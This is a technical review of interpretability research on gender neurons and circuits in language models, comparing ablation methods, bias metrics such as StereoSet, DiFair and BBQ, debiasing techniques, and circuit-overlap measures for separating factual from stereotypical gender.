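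For DiFair, Veloso and Schütze report the gap between the probabilities of the most likely masculine word and the most likely feminine word.

| Model | Sentences | Gap before | Gap with 50 removed | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | neutral | 6.48 | 2.23 | 66% |
| Llama | gender-specific | 45.57 | 15.30 | 66% |
| Olmo | neutral | 9.63 | 4.78 | 50% |
| Olmo | gender-specific | 48.26 | 26.74 | 45% |

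In Llama, removing the gender neurons shrinks the gap between the probabilities of masculine and feminine words by the same proportion whether or not the sentence contains a clue to gender. We would expect this if the neurons raise both probabilities by the same factor, because when both fall to a third, the difference between them does too.

Zakizadeh and colleagues designed DiFair to expose this kind of damage. They subtract the gap in neutral sentences from 100, so a higher score means less bias. The gap in gender-specific sentences is their measure of gender knowledge. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Calculated from the published gaps, Llama's score on neutral sentences rises from about 94 to 98, but its overall score falls from 61 to 26. Olmo's overall score falls from 63 to 42.

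Zakizadeh and colleagues had already found the same trade-off without removing any neurons. DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, smaller models trained to imitate BERT and RoBERTa, appear much less biased than the originals on neutral sentences but do far worse on gender-specific ones. In these gender-specific sentences, BERT's top prediction is a gendered word, male or female, 80% of the time, compared with 58% for DistilBERT. They suggest that the smaller models look fairer partly because all gendered words have become less likely.

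### Random and stereotype-only neurons

Veloso and Schütze also removed 50 random neurons from Llama, and no share changed by more than 0.02 points, so the damage depends on which neurons are removed. But this is an easy control to pass, because most of Llama's neurons contribute almost nothing to any particular word. A harder control would remove the top neurons for a task unrelated to gender, such as predicting "it" after "The table is nice, isn't". If that also made "she" and "he" less likely, the neurons found with the gender task would have a more general role.

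Another control removes neurons that rank high for gender words after stereotypical terms but not for the other tasks. Removing 50 of these changed none of Llama's preferred answers, and the expected word's share rose by about 0.3 points on both stereotypical and factual prompts. This suggests that the main result depends on shared neurons, and that Llama has no small group of strong neurons specific to stereotypes.

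However, the stereotype-only neurons are probably weaker. Of the top 100 neurons for the stereotype task, 57 are also on the list for factual nouns. That leaves at most 43 stereotype-only neurons, so at least 7 of the group of 50 must come from further down the ranking. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to remove shared and stereotype-only neurons with similar importance scores.

### Why the replacement value matters

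A neuron's activation is its average over a set of texts plus its deviation from that average in the current sentence. Setting the activation to zero removes both parts, while setting it to the average removes only the deviation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains in a study of attention heads.

Setting a neuron to zero and setting it to its average can have different effects on gender. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the log-odds of "she" over "he" for each unit of activation, and its activation is 3 after feminine nouns and 1 after masculine ones. Setting it to zero lowers the log-odds by 3 after feminine nouns and by 1 after masculine ones, so "he" becomes more likely after both and predictions after masculine nouns improve. Setting it to its average of 2 lowers the log-odds by 1 after feminine nouns and raises them by 1 after masculine ones. This removes the neuron's information about the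 noun but keeps its average contribution of 2 to the log-odds of "she".

Veloso and Schütze repeated the experiment with averages. The next table compares the two methods with 50 neurons removed.

| Model and prompts | Word | None removed | Set to zero | Set to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, stereotypical | expected | 67.66 | 47.03 | 61.52 |
| | neutral | 3.43 | 29.16 | 7.33 |
| Llama, factual | expected | 91.49 | 79.86 | 88.20 |
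| | neutral | 1.33 | 7.77 | 2.11 |
| Olmo, stereotypical | expected | 63.66 | 56.26 | 49.77 |
| | neutral | 9.72 | 12.63 | 17.47 |
| Olmo, factual | expected | 90.07 | 82.80 | 57.53 |
| | neutral | 1.98 | 3.71 | 17.48 |

In Llama, replacing the neurons' activations with their averages has a much smaller effect than replacing them with zeros, and it nearly eliminates the shift towards neutral words. Most of that shift must therefore come from losing the constant part of the activations. This is further evidence that the neurons support gendered words, whichever gender fits the prompt. On stereotypical prompts, the opposite gender's share rises from 28.90% to 31.16% with averages, whereas it fell with zeros.

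The pattern is reversed in Olmo. With averages, the expected word's share on factual prompts falls by 33 points instead of 7, and the opposite gender's share rises from 8% to 25%. The damage also appears on StereoSet, where the share of the unrelated completion rises from 8% to 21%. The split into average and deviation can't explain why removing less information does more harm.

One possible explanation is that the averages are unnatural values for these neurons. A gated neuron might have an activation of 2 after feminine nouns and −2 after masculine ones, so that its average is zero, a value it may never have in such sentences. Olmo's later layers may respond badly to 50 such values at once, in combinations they never received in training. Setting neurons to zero is no safer in general, since a neuron whose activation always lies between 5 and 7 never reaches zero. *How Much Do Circuits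 Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not inherently a neutral value for a component.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) divides the damage from ablation into two parts, deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of information that the model was using, and only this part shows what the ablated component contributes. Spoofing is the harm caused by the value that replaces the component's output. This value can make the model treat the sentence as a different one, or give it contradictory information.

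To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the model's predictions least:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average difference between the predictions of the original model and those of the model with the activation fixed at a

Like zero and the average, this constant contains no information about the current sentence, so any extra damage from the other two must come from spoofing. The tests used GPT-2 small and prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to". For the median component, the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as zero and 33.0% as much as the average. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the proportions may differ for single neurons. If they are similar, much of the loss of factual gender in GKnow comes from the replacement values, and the neurons matter less for factual gender than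 the results suggest.

Other studies disagree about how much the choice of replacement value matters. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) removed neurons from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters by replacing their values with zeros, averages or values from contrasting prompts. With all three methods, accuracy in a domain fell more when the removed neurons came from that domain than from another. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026), which studies models that score other models' answers, found that averages produced more variable results than zeros. The Olmo results also show that averages are not always the safer choice.

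In their study of grammar, Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that replacing activations with zero had nearly the same effects as replacing them with their average in Llama and four other models, with correlations of at least 0.988, because the averages in those models were almost exactly zero. In GPT-2, where the averages are often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541. The units in their study are coordinates of the residual stream, while those in GKnow are feed-forward neurons, which may be why the close agreement in Llama doesn't extend to GKnow.

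Spoofing matters less to a developer who only wants to know whether an edit is safe. If setting 50 neurons to zero makes Llama worse at predicting factual gender, users will get worse predictions whether or not spoofing is the cause.

### Yu and Ananiadou's selective editing

To avoid side effects, Yu and Ananiadou exclude neurons that matter mainly at the opening marker or that affect arithmetic, then set the remaining 50 to zero. The table shows the effect on five models, including Vicuna and Llava, which are built on Llama models.

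| Model | StereoSet score (higher is better) | WinoGender difference (lower is better) | Reading comprehension, % | Arithmetic, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 58.5 → 61.6 | 0.95 → 0.81 | 63.5 → 63.5 | 51.9 → 52.0 |
| Llama2-7B | 58.9 → 58.9 | 1.02 → 0.84 | 63.5 → 63.0 | 55.0 → 55.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1 → 61.0 | 1.16 → 1.05 | 66.0 → 66.5 | 2.4 → 2.8 |
| Llava-7B | 60.0 → 60.3 | 1.17 → 1.10 | 67.0 → 67.0 | 26.4 → 27.0 |
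| Llama3-8B | 59.9 → 61.4 | 0.98 → 0.79 | 65.5 → 65.5 | 84.3 → 83.4 |

The method preserves other abilities well. The largest loss on any general test is 2.5 points, on science questions in Llama3-8B. The reduction in bias is also modest, and Llama2-7B's StereoSet score doesn't change. Results improve more consistently on WinoGender, which compares the model's uncertainty about paired sentences that differ in gender.

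The StereoSet score combines two percentages. The language modelling score (LMS) is how often the model prefers a meaningful completion to an unrelated one, and the stereotype score (SS) is how often it prefers the stereotypical completion to the anti-stereotypical one. An ideal model has an LMS of 100 and an SS of 50:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

This formula can give a model a higher score after an edit damages it. For example, a model with an LMS of 90 and an SS of 67.5 scores 58.5. If an edit lowers its LMS to 75 but makes its choice between the other two completions almost random, with an SS of 53, the score rises to 70.5.

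Something like this seems to have happened in one of Yu and Ananiadou's comparisons. When they removed 50 neurons from Llama-7B using their earlier importance scores without the extra filters, its StereoSet score rose from 58.5 to 70.4, the highest of all the methods they tried on this model. This was also the most damaged version, with accuracy falling to 2.0% on arithmetic and 25.4% on science questions, where guessing among four answers would give about 25%. General tests are worth including because they can reveal this kind of damage.

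But none of these tests could reliably have detected a loss of factual gender information. StereoSet measures only the preference for stereotypes, and an edit that weakens all gender signals can improve the WinoGender score. Questions about arithmetic, science and everyday physics can be answered without linking "king" to "he". Reading comprehension might suffer if the model mixed up the people in a story, but most questions can probably be answered without factual gender information.

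The selection method wouldn't protect factual gender either. A neuron that makes "she" more likely after both "nurse" and "sister" affects gender bias but not arithmetic, so it passes both filters. The neuron in layer 20 of Llama-7B, which separates words such as "mother" and "father", looks like one of these. The edit may therefore have harmed factual gender, but the results don't show whether it did. Running the edited models on GKnow's factual prompts or DiFair's gender-specific sentences would test this.

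### Ablation as a way to reduce bias

Ablation is attractive mainly because developers don't have to retrain the model or collect new data. They can also reverse the change by restoring the activations. *Tracing Stereotypes in Pre-trained Transformers* (2026) reports that suppressing biased neurons reduced stereotypical continuations, with limited losses on software engineering tasks. Models that had been further trained for these tasks performed as well as before or slightly better, even after repeated suppression. The masking test by You and colleagues suggests that selecting neurons carefully can also help a model write in a requested gender.

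Some reported reductions in bias are very large. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa and colleagues suppressed neurons for seven kinds of bias and tested the models on questions from BBQ that ask about two people without giving enough information to choose between them, so the right answer is "unknown". The bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo. Suppressing neurons selected by activation frequency reduced the score much less, by 20%, 1% and 5% respectively.

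The BBQ score has a similar weakness to StereoSet's:

s = (1 − accuracy) × (2b − 1)

Here b is the share of stereotyped answers when the model chooses one of the two people. A model that picks answers at random chooses each person equally often, so b is 0.5 and its bias score is zero. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from a general loss of ability.

*Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) gives an example of such a loss. Permanently setting biased neurons to zero reduced bias the most at first, but the model's responses became shorter, vaguer and off-topic, even for neutral questions. The paper's method instead suppresses neurons only when a gate detects that this is needed. With gender neurons, such a gate could leave "The king laughed because" alone and intervene after "The nurse laughed because". To do so, it would have to distinguish factual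 from stereotypical gender.

Instead of removing neurons, *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) amplifies those that encode knowledge of bias, which it finds using simple questions about bias. It reports a strong reduction in bias with little loss of general ability. As with Yu and Ananiadou's method, tests of general ability don't show whether the model retains factual gender information.

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) designed the method in *Dual Debiasing* to keep factual gender. It changes the weights of several feed-forward layers to remove directions associated with stereotypes, unless those directions are also strongly associated with factual gender. In theory, it can remove the stereotype signal and leave the factual one untouched if the two use perpendicular directions and are independent given the model's internal vectors. They think a real model is unlikely to meet these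 conditions, so they use an adjustable threshold to decide which directions to keep.

To measure the result, they fit the difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she" after a profession as

p(he) − p(she) = a_s × (stereotype rating) + a_f × (factual gender rating) + constant

where the ratings come from human annotators. The coefficients a_s and a_f show how strongly each kind of gender affects the pronoun. In Llama 3 8B, their earlier method, which doesn't protect factual gender, lowered a_s from 0.262 to 0.069 and a_f from 0.333 to 0.090, a loss of about 73% for both. The new method lowered a_s to 0.140 and a_f to 0.209, losses of 47% and 37%. Limisiewicz and colleagues thus preserved more factual gender than before, but at the cost of leaving more of the stereotype in place. Even a method that can combine many neurons into one direction separated the two kinds of gender only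 partly.

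## Whether shared neurons mean a shared mechanism

Some neurons matter both when the model predicts "she" after "nurse" and when it predicts "she" after "sister", which helps explain why removing neurons to reduce stereotypes also makes the model worse at factual gender. The model may still arrive at the two pronouns in different ways, because a neuron performs one step of a long calculation, and two calculations can share a step and differ in the rest.

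A neuron near the output that makes "she" more likely and "he" less likely could be active for different reasons in different prompts. After "The sister is nice, isn't", it might be active because earlier layers have identified "sister" as a feminine noun. After "Mary said she was tired. Mary is nice, isn't", it might be active because an attention head has copied "she" from the previous sentence. The neuron would rank high for both prompts even though the mechanisms differ.

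Low overlap can be just as misleading, because two tasks can share a mechanism but few top neurons. Suppose one mechanism serves both tasks and spreads its effect evenly over 1,000 neurons, so that small random differences decide which of them reach each task's top 100. The two lists would then share about 100 × 100 / 1,000 = 10 neurons. The average overlap in Llama between GKnow tasks that predict different kinds of words is also about 10.

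### How researchers find a circuit

To compare whole calculations, researchers look for circuits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) defines a circuit as the smallest part of a model that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. The paper treats the model as a network made up of attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Each component connects to every later one, because later components read what earlier ones added to the residual stream. Counted this way, GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections and Llama 3.1 8B has about 1.6 million.

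Testing a circuit requires two prompts, such as "The nurse said that" and a corrupted version, "The man said that". The researchers run the nurse prompt, but on every connection outside the circuit they substitute the values from the man prompt. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the model should still prefer "she". Its faithfulness is

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_corrupted) / (m_full − m_corrupted)

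where m measures the preference, for example as the log-odds of "she" over "he". In GPT-2 this is about +2.0 after "The nurse said that" and −2.6 after "The man said that". A circuit that gives +1.1 therefore has a faithfulness of 3.7/4.6, or 0.80. One that makes "she" and "he" equally likely still scores 0.57, because it has undone the strong preference for "he" that came with "man".

Testing every connection separately would take too long in a large model. Hanna and colleagues instead estimate all the effects together, with a method called edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). The score of a connection from component u to component v is

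score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) × Σₖ₌₁ᵐ ∂L(z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)) / ∂zᵥ

Here zᵤ is u's output for the original prompt and z′ᵤ is its output for the corrupted one. L is a loss that rises as the preference for the right word falls, and the derivative is the slope of L with respect to v's input. The method averages this slope over m points from z′, the word embeddings of the corrupted prompt, to z, those of the original. With m = 5, the usual choice, the model processes four blends of "man" and "nurse" and then "nurse" itself.

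To simplify, suppose every quantity is a single number. If u's output is 0.6 for "nurse" and −0.4 for "man", and the average slope is −0.3, the score is (−0.4 − 0.6) × (−0.3) = 0.3. This estimates how much the loss would rise if v received u's "man" value. The circuit consists of the connections whose scores are furthest from zero.

An older version of the method measures the slope only at the original prompt and fails where that slope is flat. On a verb agreement task ("The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are"), its circuits were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 connections. EAP-IG avoids this failure but is still an approximation. For circuits of up to 500 connections on the nurse prompts, Hanna and colleagues got less faithful circuits from either version than from testing every connection directly.

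### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest way to compare two circuits is to count what they have in common. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of components or connections in both circuits by the number in at least one of them:

IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than the neuron counts in GKnow. Two lists of 100 neurons that share 70 have an IoU of 70/130, or 0.54. IoU is also lower when the sets differ in size. If a circuit of 10,000 connections lies entirely inside one of 40,000, the IoU is only 0.25.

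Cross-task faithfulness measures function instead of overlap. Researchers run the circuit they found for one task on another task's prompts and see how much of the model's performance remains. Unlike IoU, the result can change if they swap the two tasks.

Hanna and colleagues compared circuits in GPT-2 small by node overlap (the IoU of their components) and by faithfulness on each other's tasks, and found a case where the two measures gave very different results. In the Hypernymy task, the model completes "diamonds, and other" with a category, "gems". In the Capital-Country task, it completes "Tirana, the capital of" with a country, "Albania". The two circuits have a node overlap of 0.58. The Hypernymy circuit has a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital-Country, but the Capital-Country circuit has a faithfulness of only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Two variants of a number-comparison task have a similar node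 overlap, 0.64, and each variant's circuit works well on the other variant.

Across all pairs of tasks, overlap and faithfulness are strongly correlated, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for connections. Much of this correlation comes from the extremes, where circuits with almost nothing in common fail on each other's tasks and nearly identical ones succeed. Moderate overlap is a poor predictor of faithfulness because some connections matter far more than others. For example, the connection from the word embeddings to the first feed-forward layer is often crucial, but IoU weights all connections equally.

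Larger circuits tend to have higher cross-task faithfulness, which makes it weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. The Hypernymy circuit, which is much larger than most of the others, has moderate faithfulness on the nurse prompts, but few people would conclude that the model uses the same mechanism to classify diamonds and to choose a pronoun for a nurse.

### The gender circuits in GKnow

Veloso and Schütze used EAP-IG to find circuits for the eight GKnow tasks in which the model predicts a pronoun or a gender word. They added connections 10,000 at a time until each circuit recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. 10,000 connections are less than 1% of the model's total, and 100,000 are less than 7%.

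In Llama, circuits for predicting gender words have an average faithfulness of 77.2% on gender-word tasks and 72.9% on pronoun tasks. Veloso and Schütze conclude that circuits transfer better within the same kind of prediction, but the difference is small. It may be even smaller if the first average includes each circuit's score on its own task. Four gender-word tasks give 16 combinations of circuit and task. If the four circuits averaged 90% on their own tasks, the other twelve combinations would average 72.9%, the same as the pronoun tasks.

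This is a surprising contrast with the neuron lists, which depend heavily on the kind of prediction. One explanation is that the two methods cover different parts of the calculation. A circuit must include the route from the subject to the end of the prompt, because the corrupted prompt differs only in its subject. The neuron lists may cover only the last position. The model could use the same route to carry gender from "sister" to the end of the prompt, and then use different neurons to write "she" or "female".

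Veloso and Schütze found that circuits for factual and stereotypical subjects also work on each other's tasks. The circuit that predicts a gender word after a stereotypical term, as in "The nurse identifies as", has a faithfulness of 1.0 on prompts where the gender is factual, such as "She identifies as". That is higher than the score of the circuit they found for the factual prompts. They take this as evidence that factual and stereotypical gender are severely entangled.

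The corrupted prompts make this result less surprising. For both factual and stereotypical subjects, Veloso and Schütze replace a feminine subject with a masculine word and a masculine one with "woman", or use another factually gendered noun if the length doesn't match. As in Vig and colleagues' experiments, this mixes the two kinds of gender, so the stereotype circuit will include connections that carry factual gender. Replacing "nurse" with "pilot" would give a circuit for the stereotype alone, and finding that this circuit still worked on factual prompts would be more informative.

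The 80% cut-off also limits what the scores can show. A circuit can fail to reproduce up to a fifth of the performance on its own task, and the missing part could be what distinguishes that task from the others. The cut-off also helps explain how a circuit from another task can outperform a task's own circuit. The search for the "She" circuit stopped once it reached 80%, while a circuit for a harder task may have needed more connections to get there. Veloso and Schütze find that circuits for factual nouns transfer best and circuits for names worst. They suggest that this is because the nouns are more varied, but a difference in circuit size could have the same effect.

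A circuit can have a faithfulness score of 1.0 without containing everything relevant. Suppose some components add 1.2 to the preference for the right word and others subtract 0.2, so the full model reaches 1.0. A circuit that contributes 1.0 of the positive part and none of the negative part also reaches 1.0, although it lacks a sixth of the positive part and all of the negative part. EAP-IG ranks connections by the size of their effect, partly so that the negative ones are not left out. But when a circuit runs on another task, it may lack the connections that work against that task's answer.

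The most important limitation for gender neurons is that the Llama circuits treat each feed-forward layer, which has 14,336 neurons, as a single component. Suppose one neuron in layer 28 makes the model more likely to output "she" and another in the same layer makes it more likely to output "female". Both contribute to the layer's output, so the pronoun circuit and the gender-word circuit can contain the same connections out of layer 28 even if they have no neurons in common. The circuits in GKnow and the neuron lists are therefore separate evidence, and neither can confirm the other.

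Veloso and Schütze also found that the connections shared by all the gender tasks differ between the two models. In Llama's middle layers, these connections mostly involve attention heads, while in Olmo they mostly link feed-forward layers. This is consistent with the larger neuron overlaps in Olmo, but it could also mean that the two models transmit gender in different ways.

### Gendered pronouns and other tasks

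GKnow compares gender tasks only with each other, so its results can't show how well a circuit for a non-gender task would do. Two other studies include a gendered pronoun task alongside tasks unrelated to gender.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compared circuits for ten main tasks in five models, including Llama 3 8B and OLMo 7B. Five tasks concern the form of language, such as verb agreement and gendered pronouns, and the other five involve reasoning or facts. The pronoun prompts have explicitly gendered subjects, as in "The heroine went home because", and the corrupted version replaces "heroine" with "hero".

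Every circuit contained every feed-forward layer in the model. The circuits for "she" and for the capital of France therefore share all their feed-forward layers, so a shared layer is little evidence of shared neurons. Most of the connections common to all circuits link feed-forward layers, at every depth of the model. When the researchers left out this common part, the circuits shrank by half or more.

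The rest of the comparison depends on the measure. Two circuits typically share few connections, with a median IoU of 0.11 over all pairs and 0.15 between tasks about form. The pronoun circuit is small, and most other circuits contain a fairly large part of it. But containing the right connections doesn't guarantee good performance. The median cross-task faithfulness is only 0.11 between two tasks about form, and 0.01 and 0.05 when only one task is about form.

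The 2025 study by Hanna and colleagues also repeats the comparison with what they call neurons. These are coordinates of a component's output, like the units of Vig and colleagues, not feed-forward neurons. The circuits generally overlapped little, but those for tasks about form still worked better on each other's tasks than on other tasks. So even with smaller units, the overlap between circuits did not match how well they worked on each other's tasks.

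*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) gives exact scores for a similar pronoun task, which uses pairs such as "The mother cried because" and "The father cried because". Every task's circuit contains the top 2.5% of connections, so differences in circuit size can't explain the results. The table shows how well the pronoun and verb-agreement circuits work on their own tasks and on each other's.

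| Model | Pronoun circuit on verbs | Verb circuit on verbs | Verb circuit on pronouns | Pronoun circuit on pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.94 | 1.60 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.22 | 1.13 | 0.48 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.09 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.60 | 1.01 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.30 | 1.09 | 0.07 | 0.88 |

In Llama, the pronoun circuit recovers 94% of the full model's performance on verb agreement, while the verb circuit recovers only 49% on pronouns. Most of this gap comes from how the scores are scaled. The verb circuit reaches 160% of the full model's performance on its own task, probably because it leaves out connections that work against the right verb. Relative to that score, the pronoun circuit reaches 59% on verb agreement, not much more than the 49% in the other direction.

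The other models show no consistent direction of transfer either. In all three Qwen models, the verb circuit does better on pronouns than the pronoun circuit does on verbs, while in Gemma the reverse is true. But in four of the five models, a circuit for choosing between "is" and "are" recovers about half or more of the preference for the right pronoun. Like the reflexive-pronoun results of Kryvosheieva and colleagues, this suggests that gender tasks partly depend on mechanisms for agreement in general.

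The pronoun circuit also recovers 41% to 58% of the performance on "roses, and other" in Llama and the Qwen models. Perhaps both tasks require the model to look up a property of a noun, such as that a mother is female or a rose is a flower. But the circuit for roses recovers at most 20% of the performance on pronouns, so it must lack something that the pronoun task needs.

The other seven circuits, for arithmetic, spelling out formulas and parsing, recover at most 5% on pronouns in any of the five models. This makes the GKnow results more convincing. If an unrelated circuit of similar size would score close to zero, the 72.9% transfer from gender words to pronouns is unlikely to come from connections that every task uses. The gender circuits would then have to share something more specific, related to gender, agreement or nouns for people.

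Such a comparison is necessary because unrelated circuits don't always score close to zero. In Llama, the pronoun circuit scores 0.41 on a task where the model must decide which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. The task's own circuit scores only 0.51, and eight of the nine other circuits score between 0.40 and 0.45. The pronoun circuit's score is therefore not good evidence that pronouns and arithmetic share a mechanism.

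### Several mechanisms behind one pronoun

The study of pronoun fidelity by Trinley and colleagues suggests that a model can have several ways of choosing a pronoun active at once, rather than the single circuit per task assumed so far. If a text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer, a model referring back to the technician could use the stated pronoun "they", the most recent pronoun "she", or the stereotypical pronoun "he".

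Trinley and colleagues use a method called Distributed Alignment Search to look for directions in the residual stream that carry each of the three. The method learns a rotation of the residual stream vector, swaps some of the rotated coordinates between two prompts, and rotates the result back. If the swap changes the pronoun as the hypothesis predicts, those directions carry the information. At the best layer in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the swap had the predicted effect in 78% of cases for the stated pronoun, 74% for the stereotype and 78% for the most recent pronoun.

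The researchers tested each set of directions on prompts designed for the others and found that the directions for the stated pronoun overlap with those for the stereotype. In Gemma 2 9B, on prompts that isolate the stereotype, the directions for the stereotype worked in 70% of cases and those for the stated pronoun in 44%. The directions for the most recent pronoun worked in none of these cases, but they worked in 99% of cases on prompts that isolate recency.

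The attention heads may explain why these two overlap. Trinley and colleagues identified retrieval heads, which retrieve the pronoun tied to an occupation, and other heads that repeat the latest pronoun. Removing 11 retrieval heads from OLMo 2 7B lowered its accuracy from 80% to 16%, while removing 11 random heads made no difference. In Qwen 2.5 7B, removing a single head that repeats the latest pronoun raised accuracy from 46% to 90%, so this repetition had been causing many of the errors. In Llama, however, removing its 11 retrieval heads did no more harm than removing random ones.

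The researchers propose that stated and stereotypical pronouns use the same route because both are attached to the occupation, though the stated pronoun comes from the text and the stereotypical one from training. If this is right, the same heads can carry both kinds of information, so finding the same components in two tasks doesn't show whether the model used the same knowledge. Similarly, neurons that matter for both "nurse" and "sister" might write "she" at the end of one route, whatever information arrived there.

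A mixture of the three mechanisms explains 91% to 99.5% of behaviour. This percentage measures how similar the mixture's predicted probability distribution over "he", "she" and "they" is to the model's, not how often the mixture predicts the right pronoun. A single mechanism already scores between 0.70 and 0.99 on this measure. In Llama 3.1 8B, recency alone scores 0.966 and all three together score 0.970. In OLMo 2 13B, leaving the stated pronoun out of the mixture improves the score from 0.953 to 0.975.

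The researchers fitted the mixture by swapping the whole residual stream, so its high scores don't confirm that the learned directions are correct. Trinley and colleagues also acknowledge that some other single mechanism might explain the results equally well. The swaps and the removal of attention heads provide stronger evidence for several mechanisms.

### Neurons, directions and features

Trinley and colleagues searched for directions because a model can spread one concept over many neurons and use one neuron for several concepts. Lists of neurons can then be the wrong thing to compare.

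Two tasks can share neurons but represent gender along different directions in activation space. Suppose two neurons matter for both a pronoun task and a name task. When the subject changes from masculine to feminine, both activations rise by 1 in the pronoun task. In the name task, the first rises by 1 and the second falls by 1. The changes are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, since 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. A later layer that responds to the sum of the two activations would detect the subject's gender in the pronoun task but not in the name task.

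Learned features, such as those of sparse autoencoders, are another way to represent what many neurons do together. The informal post *Micro-experiment* describes a small test of such features in Gemma 2 2B with the prompts "John was a young" and "Mary was a young". Among the features with a large effect on the answer, gender features supplied 73.8% of the activation for "woman" but only 28.8% for "man". Slightly suppressing the female features changed "woman" to "man", but suppressing the male features much more strongly did not produce a feminine noun.

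The post suggests that male is the model's default and that the female features override it. This is at most a hint, because it rests on only two prompts and an improvised measure. If it is true more generally, we shouldn't expect one symmetrical mechanism that produces "she" for some subjects and "he" for others. The model might produce "woman" only when there is evidence for it, and "man" otherwise. A neuron that ranks high for feminine prompts could then have no masculine counterpart.

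Researchers also have good reasons to keep working with neurons. A neuron is part of the model, with its own input and output vectors, while directions and features depend on how researchers train them. A search over all possible directions may find one that changes the prediction when researchers swap it, even if the model makes little use of it in ordinary sentences. With neurons, researchers who use the same scoring method and prompts at least get the same list.

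Neurons may also be precise enough to describe circuits. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues argue that a small number of neurons can make up a circuit. If so, researchers don't have to replace neurons with learned features to get a compact description. Shabalin and Piotrowski's results support this view for strong activations, but less so for moderate ones.

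Marks and colleagues (2024) built circuits from sparse autoencoder features, which Hanna and colleagues describe as more fine-grained than neurons. Hanna and colleagues left these features out of their 2025 comparison because using them would have required autoencoders for all five models. They also left out connections between individual neurons because there were too many possible ones.

The most useful next step for GKnow would be to find circuits made of feed-forward neurons, which would combine its neuron and circuit analyses. These circuits could show whether the neurons that tasks share also have the same connections, which neither a list of neurons nor a circuit of whole layers can show. If the circuits needed thousands of neurons with small effects, that would be a reason to look for directions instead.

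### Evidence for one mechanism

Olmo's L29N6458 is a good neuron to test because it separates "she" from "he" and matters for two kinds of prediction. To show that it belongs to the same mechanism in each task, researchers would need to know what activates it, what it affects, and whether its activation in one task can replace its activation in another.

A shared neuron's inputs are the most informative evidence of whether two tasks share a mechanism. Since x is a rescaled sum, researchers can calculate how much each attention head and earlier neuron contributes to g · x and k · x, the products that determine a gated neuron's activation. If the same heads contribute most after both "sister" and "nurse", the tasks probably share more than their last step. If the main heads differ, two separate mechanisms activate the same neuron.

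The targets are less informative for a neuron so close to the output. Its output vector is fixed, so its direct effect on the choice between "she" and "he" is the same for every subject, apart from the final rescaling. Finding an early neuron that affects the same later neurons in several tasks would be more interesting, because those later neurons could have responded differently.

Cross-task faithfulness doesn't test whether activations are interchangeable. As Kisako and colleagues point out, running a circuit on another task transfers only the list of connections, and all the activations come from the new task's prompts. A direct test would record the neuron's activation when the model reads "The sister is nice, isn't" and insert it when the model reads "The nurse is nice, isn't". If the model uses the neuron in the same way for both prompts, its prediction should hardly change, while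 inserting the activation from "The brother is nice, isn't" should shift the prediction towards "he".

The size of the shift is predictable. Suppose the neuron's score is 1.5 higher for "she" than for "he", and its activation is 0.9 after "nurse" and −0.8 after "brother". Inserting the second value should change the log-odds of "she" over "he" by (−0.8 − 0.9) × 1.5 = −2.55, which divides the odds by about 13. But a neuron with this output vector would have nearly the same effect even if the model normally kept it at zero in both sentences. So the test is only meaningful together with the neuron's natural activations, which should differ between "sister" and "brother" and, in the same direction, between "nurse" and "pilot". Single neurons usually have small effects, so it would make sense to swap the whole group of shared neurons as well.

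*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) reports a test of this kind on attention heads in GPT-2 medium. In one task, the model reads a sentence about Matthew and Robert and has to complete "Robert gave a ring to" with "Matthew". In the other, it has to give the colour of one of three objects. The two circuits share 25 of their 32 most important heads. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others copy the answer from the text.

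The two tasks differ mainly between these two steps. In the name task, a few inhibition heads steer the copying heads away from the repeated name. These heads are also active in the colour task, but there they respond to all the colours and slightly reduce the preference for the right one. The same head can therefore be active in two tasks but help with only one. Many searches for gender neurons measure only activations, so they would not detect this difference.

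Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads in the colour task so that they behaved as they did in the name task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the name circuit. This is better evidence of a common mechanism than the overlap of 25 heads, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to correctly predict the effect of a new intervention in the other. In a comparable experiment on gender neurons, researchers would study a group of neurons with "sister" and "brother", then use the results to predict the effect of changing those neurons after "nurse" and "pilot".

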